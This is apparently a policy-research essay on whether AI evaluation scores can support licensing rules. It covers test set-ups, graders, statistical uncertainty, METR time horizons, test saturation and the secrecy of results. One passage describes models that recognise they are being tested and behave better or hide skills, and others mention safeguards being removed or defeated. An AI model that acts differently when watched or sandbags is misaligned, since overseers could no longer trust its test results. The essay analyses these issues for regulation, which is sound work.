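The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the rules and win, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human players. The games have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, has measured the same models in two set-ups.

In the standard set-up, every model gets the same minimal software and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted set-up, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the adapted one. A smaller budget does not explain the lower score, since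 the standard run cost $24,200 and the adapted run $4,100. A regulator that refused any model scoring 80% or more on a test like this would refuse GPT-6.2 Astra if it used the adapted set-up, but not if it used the standard one.

Mixing set-ups also distorts comparisons over time. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6, eight weeks later, at 99.95%, a rise of 92 percentage points. But the earlier score came from the standard set-up and the later one from the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for GPT-6 in the standard set-up, so the like-for-like rise was about 55 points.

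OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of later models found gains at least as large.

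OpenAI looked for better settings because the low score was embarrassing, but a developer would have no such reason to question a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard set-up shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A licensing authority would care more about the adapted score, since a criminal would use the best software available. But that score is harder to standardise, because each developer builds different features.

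Testers also choose how much a model may reason before it acts. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% at the low setting, so more reasoning did not always raise its score. In the adapted set-up it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, although scores that close to the maximum have little room to vary.

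The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of its attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For a set of such tasks, a laboratory that counts successful attempts could correctly report about 10%, and one that counts tasks solved at least once could correctly report about 65%.

Government testers have tried to find out which of these choices matter most. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the EU, has run three joint exercises. In the third, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-source models on hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They started with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per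 attempt, then varied the settings.

Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. A rule that fixed one temperature could therefore put some models at a disadvantage. The models also ran into faults in the testers' virtual computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores. The testers studied only two models, with limited statistical power, and warned that stronger models might make better use of a higher token limit.

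### Safeguards on or off

A model that scores 5% on a test of dangerous chemistry may not know the answers, or it may have refused to give them. Testers who have only the public version often cannot tell which. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that limits on the number of queries to a released model can also stop testers from running enough trials. CAISI often gets a version with reduced safeguards, but the access developers give outside evaluators varies.

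If model X scores 5% in its public version and model Y scores 30% with its safeguards removed, a regulator cannot conclude from those scores that Y is more dangerous. It could test both models with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards shows what somebody could get by defeating them, and the score with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could get. If the developer releases the weights for download, the score without safeguards matters more, because users can train the refusals away.

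Testers also get different amounts of time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Even if both follow the same written method, a team with a month can design tests for a particular model, fix faults and run everything again, while a hurried team cannot.

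### Tasks and graders

OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged a hypothetical 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could have been up to 3.7 points higher or lower, depending on its results on the other nine. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings.

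Differences between whole sets of tasks can be much larger. In the joint exercise, testers also checked whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, would commit fraud or leak private information. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier joint exercise that used conversations instead of tool use, the highest pass rates reached about 99%. UK AISI thought this might mean agents are harder to make safe, but the two exercises also used different models and covered different topics.

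The definition of a pass can change the result. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it carried out any part of a malicious request or flatly refused a harmless one. A team that counted every refusal as safe would give the same agent a higher score.

Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model to mark the answers. The exercise compared two grader models with human annotators. One disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. In most languages the graders were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. A regulator that used human markers for one developer and a lenient AI grader for another would favour the second.

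Human grading is also imperfect. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* notes that people and automated graders can reach inconsistent verdicts because they judge a task and its context differently. For example, whether an assistant should have sent a colleague's phone number to a supplier depends on the office. Hacking challenges are easier to grade because the model either finds the hidden password or does not.

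### Models that change after the test

A test result describes the model that the testers ran, which may not be the one on sale a few months later. ARC Prize's results page lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026 and a version labelled 1017 on 17 October. The score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, rose from 72.9% to 78.1%. If ARC Prize tested both versions the same way, the model improved by about five points in five weeks while its name barely changed.

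A model can also change without new training. The company that runs it may compress it to save money, or reduce the amount of text it can take in at once. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance the international network agreed in July, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It tells evaluators to record the version, the provider and all the settings. Those records can show a regulator that something has changed, but the regulator would have to rerun the test to learn whether the change mattered.

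### Chance near the line

Suppose a regulator has solved all these problems. It gives every model 40 tasks that require dangerous skills and refuses a licence to any model that solves 25% or more of them. Model A solves 12 tasks (30%) and is refused, while Model B solves 9 (22.5%) and gets its licence.

The tasks are a sample of all the dangerous things someone might ask a model to do, so the scores are estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 45% for model A and about 12% to 38% for model B. Both intervals contain the 25% line, so model A's true score may be below it and model B's above it.

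To find out how many tasks it would take to tell these two models apart, a statistician would use the formula

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates, here 0.30 and 0.225. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 540 tasks for each model, more than thirteen times as many as the regulator used.

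A licence depends on whether each model is above or below the line, which can be harder to establish. With the same confidence and power, showing that a model with a true rate of 30% is above a 25% line would take about 610 tasks. Showing that a model with a true rate of 22.5% is below it would take about 2,300, because the gap is half as wide.

With only 40 tasks, licensing errors would be common. A model with a true rate of 30% would score below the threshold and get a licence about one time in five. A model with a true rate of 22.5% would be refused about four times in ten.

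The regulator could decide in advance whether an uncertain result counts for or against the applicant. If it refused a licence only when the whole confidence interval lay above the 25% line, a model would have to solve at least 16 of the 40 tasks to be refused. If it granted a licence only when the whole interval lay below the line, a model could solve no more than four. For models that solved between 5 and 15 tasks, as A and B did, the test cannot show which side of the line they are on. More applications would probably depend on the rule for these models than on the 25% line itself, so a workable criterion has to include such a rule.

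Running the same tasks again narrows only part of the uncertainty. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks show quite precisely how the model does on those tasks, but the tasks are still only 40 examples of dangerous work. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, makes a similar distinction in its report AI 800-3. As Future Ethics summarises it, evaluators confuse accuracy on a test's own questions with accuracy across the wider subject, and often calculate confidence intervals with methods that do not fit the measure they are estimating. NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between attempts.

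A regulator could avoid the wider claim by defining the criterion as performance on its fixed list of 40 tasks. The result would be more precise, but the regulator would have to justify its choice of tasks.

### Testing the remedies

A fixed core of tasks would do the most to make scores comparable. It can also reduce the number of tasks needed to tell two models apart, because the regulator can look only at the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If model A solved everything model B did and a few tasks more, about 100 shared tasks would be enough instead of 540. If the tasks they solved overlapped no more than expected by chance, the regulator would still need about 540.

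Developers could train on the core if they knew its contents, so somebody has to keep at least part of it private and replace it as it ages. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that handle images as well as text. But NIST's August 2026 draft framework helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. That suits a hospital choosing software, but it will not give a licensing authority comparable scores.

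**Minimum elicitation rules** would set the least effort testers must make to bring out a model's abilities. NAAIMES recommends always scoring answers by the same criteria, but lets testers adjust prompts and settings for each model when they want to know what it can do at its best. Adjusting for each model seems right for dangerous skills, because the two models in the joint exercise responded differently to temperature. The rules could require testers to make a minimum number of attempts, use the developer's own memory features, and search for the best settings before the official run.

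That search uses up tasks. NAAIMES advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of tasks and take the reported score from another, since otherwise they may fit the prompts to the tasks being scored. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Of the 40 tasks in the example, only 8 to 12 would count toward that score. A model that solved 3 out of 10 would have a confidence interval from about 11% to 60%. To keep 540 tasks for the final score, the regulator would need between 1,800 and 2,700 in total. NAAIMES adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a large enough bank would need a smaller share for tuning, so the total may be lower, but it would still be far above 40.

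**Reference models** are older models that the laboratory retests in each round. If a reference model with unchanged weights scored 20% last year and scores 26% now, something in the test has changed. This check is easy to run, but it does not show how to correct other models' scores, because the same change can affect models by different amounts. On ARC-AGI-3, switching from the standard to the adapted set-up raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points and its sister model Sol's by 43, from 54.9% to 98.2%. Subtracting six points from every new model's score would therefore be a guess. Several reference models of different strengths would help, and the laboratory could rerun them all whenever it changed its software.

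**Blind repeats by a second laboratory** would catch faults that a team cannot see in its own work, such as the broken virtual computers. The second team would run the test without knowing the first team's score. Two competent laboratories could easily score the same model at 12 out of 40 and 9 out of 40 on separate samples of tasks, so the regulator would have to interpret differences carefully. Repeating the same tasks many times in both places would measure the difference between laboratories better. The regulator could learn how much to trust a single test by retesting only a sample of models, plus every model that scored close to the pass mark. Europe's chemical database could not provide that information.

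Reporting standards are the easiest remedy to adopt. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for publishing the results of chemical and biological tests. It asks for the number of tasks, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, how the graders compared with humans, the uncertainty in the score, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the checklist covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. Two reports could meet every item and still be impossible to compare, but readers could at least see why.

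Developers would also have to know which test results should worry them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. The industry therefore has no pass mark that a regulator could adopt.

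Official guidance has moved in the same direction as STREAM. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, with comments due by the end of March 2026. The network's guidance builds on that draft and covers tests in which software grades the answers. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps people, and does not explain how to interpret results. So it would not cover a repeat of the British virus-protocol study. After a meeting in Seoul in July, the members planned to align on further practices, particularly for agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

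### What needs a law

The testers can do much of this by agreement. Government institutes already share methods, and they could adopt a common core of tasks without a legislature's approval, much as OECD members agreed on how to test chemicals. But they cannot make a developer cooperate. Under a voluntary system, a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test, offer only the public version of its model, or allow only three days of testing. The models with missing or weak results may then be the ones a regulator most needs to compare.

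| Remedy | What testers can agree among themselves | What needs legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core of tasks | The tasks, marking rules and number of attempts | Making every frontier developer take the test |
| Minimum elicitation rules | The minimum effort and how to document it | A version without safeguards, the developer's best settings and tools, and enough time |
| Reference models | Use of open-weight models, which anyone can keep | Continued access to closed models after the developer retires them |
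| Blind repeats | Common methods and acceptance of each other's results | Access for a second laboratory before release |
| Reporting standards | The content of the testers' own reports | Disclosure of the developer's own results, including unwelcome ones |

A mandate that only required access could provide most of what is in the right-hand column. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department's testers could remove safeguards and keep a copy of each model as a reference, if the department interpreted its powers to allow this. But if officials rewrote the tests for each model, nobody could compare the results across models, even with compulsory access.

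A law would also have to cover changes made to a model after the test. The American AI Security Act would require a new review for a "substantially modified" model, but a regulator would have to define that phrase. One option is to rerun the core tasks after every update and call a change substantial if the score moves by more than the test's normal variation. With 40 tasks, that variation is so large that a model could improve a good deal before its score crossed the threshold.

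## Can a criterion survive constant change in the tests?

A fixed core of tasks would let a regulator compare the models it tests in one year, but AI tests become outdated quickly, so the regulator would soon have to change the core. A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them. Testers also replace old tests with better ones, which puts old and new scores on different scales. And a test can stop predicting what models do in use, even while it still separates them clearly. A harder version of the same test would fix saturation, but it might predict real behaviour no better than the old one.

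MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, shows how fast a test can saturate. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when researchers published the exam in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. They cannot go much higher without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A regulator that decided in 2020 to refuse any model that scored at least 80% would have been refusing every leading model by 2024, and could not have told from the scores which of them deserved the most concern.

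### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group, designed a measure that can place models of very different ability on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. The measure, called a time horizon, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

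To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function that CAISI used for its DeepSeek scale. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

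A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software work with answers that a computer can check, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do any two-hour job.

METR's measure saturates too, but in a different way, with its estimates becoming less certain. METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves to fit its curve, and none of its tasks took people more than about 30 hours. By early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May METR warned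 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would fix this, but somebody has to time people doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers could also take several weeks away from their jobs.

METR did build a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented results that included tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Software cannot mark some of the new tasks because they call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful, but rated newer models' designs as borderline, compared with clearly inadequate a year before,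 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

### A legal limit on a changing scale

METR had already revised its tasks once. In January METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which brought the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let a model score without doing the work. METR also moved to the testing software that the UK's AI Security Institute develops. It then retested some of the same models.

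Suppose in 2025 Congress had barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 100 minutes. The table shows what would have happened to six models if the agency had adopted the new version.

| Model | Horizon on 2025 tasks (minutes) | Horizon on 2026 tasks (minutes) | Result under a 100-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | Licensed both times |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | Licensed both times |
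| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | Licensed, then refused |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | Licensed, then refused |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | Refused both times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | Refused both times |

Under a three-hour limit, Opus 4 and o3 would have stayed licensed, but GPT-5 would have gone from licensed to refused. The new estimates generally lay within METR's old confidence intervals, so researchers had little reason to be troubled by them, but a developer whose unchanged model had become illegal would have had good reason to be.

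Congress could have prevented this by writing the 2025 version into the law, but officials would then have had to keep using tasks that METR had dropped as faulty. That version also had too few long tasks, which left the upper bound for Opus 4.5 at 4.4 times the estimate.

Errors in the calculation can also change a result. Until March 2026, METR's software contained a mistaken penalty term that made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Becker's figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 probably predates the correction, and the 12-hour figure follows it. If the limit had been 14 hours, the error would have kept Opus 4.6 off the market.

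Reasonable choices of method can change the results about as much as mistakes do. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR counted only the private ones, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Fitting other reasonable curves to the results lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the tasks, the formula and how to handle doubtful data.

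Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times are also uncertain, since METR had to use expert estimates for 29% of the tasks.

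METR's overall trend is much more robust than its figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the treatment of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Unfortunately, a licensing authority needs to know how capable one model is more than how fast the field is moving.

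### When scores stop predicting use

Real work is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tests, public models have similar success with tasks several times that long.

Part of the gap comes from the human times METR uses. Its volunteers and contractors are new to the project, so they need longer than an employee who already knows it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and that its tasks seldom involve scarce resources or other agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based and internal estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. It puts the benchmark-based estimates at 33 times OpenAI's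 internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those multiples are rough because the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolated from another index and the OpenAI figure includes the author's own adjustments.

A constant gap between test scores and ability on other tasks would do little harm, since a regulator could allow for it when setting the limit. A widening gap would be worse, and it may occur because developers can train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark. Scores on those tasks may then rise faster than ability on everything else, and a fixed limit would become stricter each year without any official deciding to tighten it. The distortion probably varies with the danger being tested. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so tests with checkable answers may predict hacking ability fairly well, but they may predict much less about a long biological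 project in which mistakes take weeks to show.

Models' awareness of testing causes a different error. Anthropic acknowledges in the system cards it publishes with its models that recent ones often suspect they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a customer, or hide a skill, and so pass when it would otherwise have failed.

This weakens a pass as evidence more than a fail. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all models are unsafe, and that the test catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a model that fails has a 90% chance. If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave perfectly during it, the test catches only 45% of the unsafe models. The chance that a passing model is unsafe rises from 10% to 38%, while the chance that a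 failing model is unsafe drops only from 90% to 82%.

A fail is still not conclusive, because a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it would not do in a real situation. But after a fail, testers have a record of the harmful act and can try to reproduce it in a more realistic setting, whereas a pass gives them no such act to examine. A sensible evidence rule would let a fail stand until the developer had fixed the problem and passed a new test, and would require other evidence besides a pass, such as monitoring after release. European officials considered a similar asymmetry for predictions about chemicals.

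### Changing the test without changing the rule

Congress could define the harm in the law and leave the method of testing for it to the agency. The law might forbid the release of a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The agency would publish guidance that named the current test, the score that counted as substantial help and the reasons for choosing it. When the test saturated, the agency would reissue the guidance. Drug law works in a similar way, since the 1962 amendments require well-controlled investigations and the FDA's regulation spells out what those are. S. 2938, by contrast, would put its 10^26 threshold in the statute, where only Congress could change it.

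Changing the tests makes licensing less predictable, because a developer could start training a model under one set of guidance and apply for a licence under another. The agency could reduce this uncertainty by numbering each version of the test and judging each application under the version in force on a fixed date, such as the day the developer announced the training run. It would also have to announce in advance whether a new version reopened old licences, as o3's case shows. Courts limit how far an agency can change a binding standard simply by reissuing guidance, so some revisions would need public comment and more time.

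Review dates have to match the speed of the field. Newsroom America reports that horizons on METR's original plot doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. At that rate, even if the hardest tasks in a test were ten times longer than the best model could manage, models would reach the limit of the test in about thirteen months. Chemical regulators could use the same fish test for decades, but an AI regulator would probably need a review at least once a year, and a trigger for an earlier one. METR's 16-hour warning suggests that the trigger could be the point beyond which the measurement stops being reliable. The criterion would also have to cover models that went beyond that point before the new test was ready. The agency could refuse them or decide on other evidence, but developers should know which it would do.

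When a test is updated, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same models and adjust the limit to match. Between METR's two versions, Opus 4's horizon rose by 18% and o3's by 29%. Raising the 100-minute limit by the same percentages would give a new limit of between 118 and 129 minutes. Both models would keep their licences at 129 minutes, but o3 would lose its licence at 118. With only two models near the limit, the agency could not narrow that range much. It also could not use a conversion factor from models further from the limit, because GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

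METR also changed one thing at a time where it could, running five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. But METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the change in horizons, and that most of the change came from the new tasks and from chance. A regulator that replaced tasks and software together, without this check, could not have told a developer why its model's result had changed.

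### Linking tests statistically

Running every old model on every new test soon becomes impractical. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), applies much the same formula as CAISI's DeepSeek scale to whole benchmarks and adds a value, α, for how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability. The software estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together, using every available score.

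Models that have taken more than one of the tests link them. Suppose α is 1 for two tests. On the old test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On the new test, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C one unit above B. Although A and C never took the same test, C is therefore two units above A. The formula predicts that C would score about 88% on the old test. A regulator could use this link to carry a limit from one test to the next.

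The comparison in this example depends on model B. If B had scored close to the maximum on the old test, nobody could tell whether it was three units above A or ten, and C's position would be just as uncertain. A regulator therefore has to link the tests before the old one saturates. B must also take both tests in equivalent conditions, because the effect of a change in set-up, like the one that moved scores on ARC-AGI-3, would carry over to every model measured on the new test. Epoch AI calls its work an early attempt and lists like-for-like scores among the things that still need improvement.

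A similar problem arises when tests share too few results. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Because few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to notes entitled *Epoch AI*. The index is still useful for tracking one company over time. METR used it to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026)). A government with classified tests would have to run many widely tested models through them, or its scores would not be directly comparable with anyone else's.

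The index also measures general capability, which is a poor basis for refusing a licence. A model could be average overall but unusually good at designing toxins, and a single combined score would not show that. A regulator would do better to link successive tests of the same danger, such as three generations of hacking tests. Linking does not help if all the tests have stopped predicting how models perform in real use, because the linked scores still contain the errors the tests share.

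Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the group keeps the scale steady as it adds benchmarks. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning) at 150, and plans to hold those two scores roughly in place. Other models' scores can shift when new data arrive, so a model licensed at 149 might score 151 after an update without being retested. A regulator would have to freeze the version of the index it used for each decision.

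The regulator could also define the limit by a model instead of a number. It might refuse a licence to any model that was significantly better than GPT-5 at helping an amateur with a pathogen, on whichever test was current. "Better than GPT-5" would keep its meaning when the tasks changed, although a new test might favour one of the two models. The regulator would still have to justify choosing GPT-5, and it would need a working copy of GPT-5.

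### What to keep when a test is retired

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer publicly available, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A regulator should therefore store the weights, software and settings of each model it tests so that it can run the model on future tests.

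Transcripts, the full records of what a model did in each attempt, also keep much of their value. Staff can rescore them if they find a fault in the original scoring, and can search them for cheating that nobody had thought of at the time. METR publishes its results for each attempt, so Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate the horizons years after METR first tested some of the models. But staff cannot tell from a transcript how the model would have handled a different task.

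Human baselines stay useful as long as their tasks do, so testers who carry 50 timed tasks over into a new version do not have to pay people to do them again. But few baselines exist for long tasks, where they matter most. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that METR expected to take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only 5. It estimates that four in five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that four in five expert guesses fall within a factor of four. New baselines may also get harder to collect as professionals come to rely on AI for the same work. An agency that expects to write licensing rules in a few years would do well to pay for baselines now.

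A score alone preserves almost no information about how a model did. Suppose the agency with the 40-task test had recorded only that model B scored 22.5% and passed. After retiring those tasks, it could not work out which nine B had solved, whether a second marker would have agreed, or how B would score on the next test.

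## Can secret or confidential results support a public rule?

An agency that stores a model's weights and transcripts can determine years later how the model performed on a test that no longer exists. Outsiders can do the same only if the agency shows them the records, and it often has good reasons to refuse. S. 2938 would classify the Energy Department's tests, and developers would hand over code and training data that they keep secret from one another. Yet a licensing criterion has to be public so that developers can predict their results from it, and people who doubt the threshold need some way to check how it was set.

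### Why a test result might be secret

Suppose government testers find that an unreleased model can break into the control software of a water plant. Their record might reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about, and officials would classify it to keep foreign governments from finding out. It might also reveal trade secrets to rivals, such as how strong the developer's next product is and how the company trained it. And it might contain the prompts that made the attack work, which a criminal could copy. This last reason for secrecy is hazard, meaning that publication would itself increase the danger. Hazard also applies to the test questions, since a developer that saw them could train its model to do badly on them.

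One document can be sensitive for all these reasons, but they call for different treatment.

| Reason for secrecy | What publication would give away | How long it stays sensitive | What an agency can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | What the government can do and which weaknesses it knows about | Often years | Publish the threshold, classify the method, and let people with security clearances check it |
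| Trade secrets | A developer's methods and unreleased products | Often months, until newer models replace the old | Pool results, wait, or pay for the use of the data |
| Hazard | Attack methods and test questions | Until someone fixes the flaw or retires the question; for weapons, perhaps indefinitely | Publish the finding without the recipe, and replace questions regularly |

GAO has shown how an agency can withhold hazardous details and publish most of the rest. In the spring of 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get attack plans out of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO published that finding but left out the prompts and the methods for getting past the safeguards. Readers cannot repeat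 the tests, but they know what GAO attempted, how long it took and what resulted. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the four platforms, so the results could not have supported a pass mark even if it had published everything.

### What the US government withheld in 2026

The June executive order classified the NSA-led cyber benchmark and let officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It did not classify the voluntary framework, which sets the terms under which developers submit their models. Over the next five months, the administration withheld much more than the benchmark.

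On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. The Journal's unnamed sources described growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

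Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking him to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the halt and explain why CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter also shows that the halt was not complete, since CAISI and the UK's AISI had published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

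The case for withholding test results is weakest for Chinese open-weight models. CAISI tests them without any agreement with their developers, so only national security or the danger of publishing the results could justify keeping them secret.

When the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, an official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the text with selected companies. People briefed on those meetings said the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). If they were right, publishing the framework would have revealed vague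 criteria more than sensitive information.

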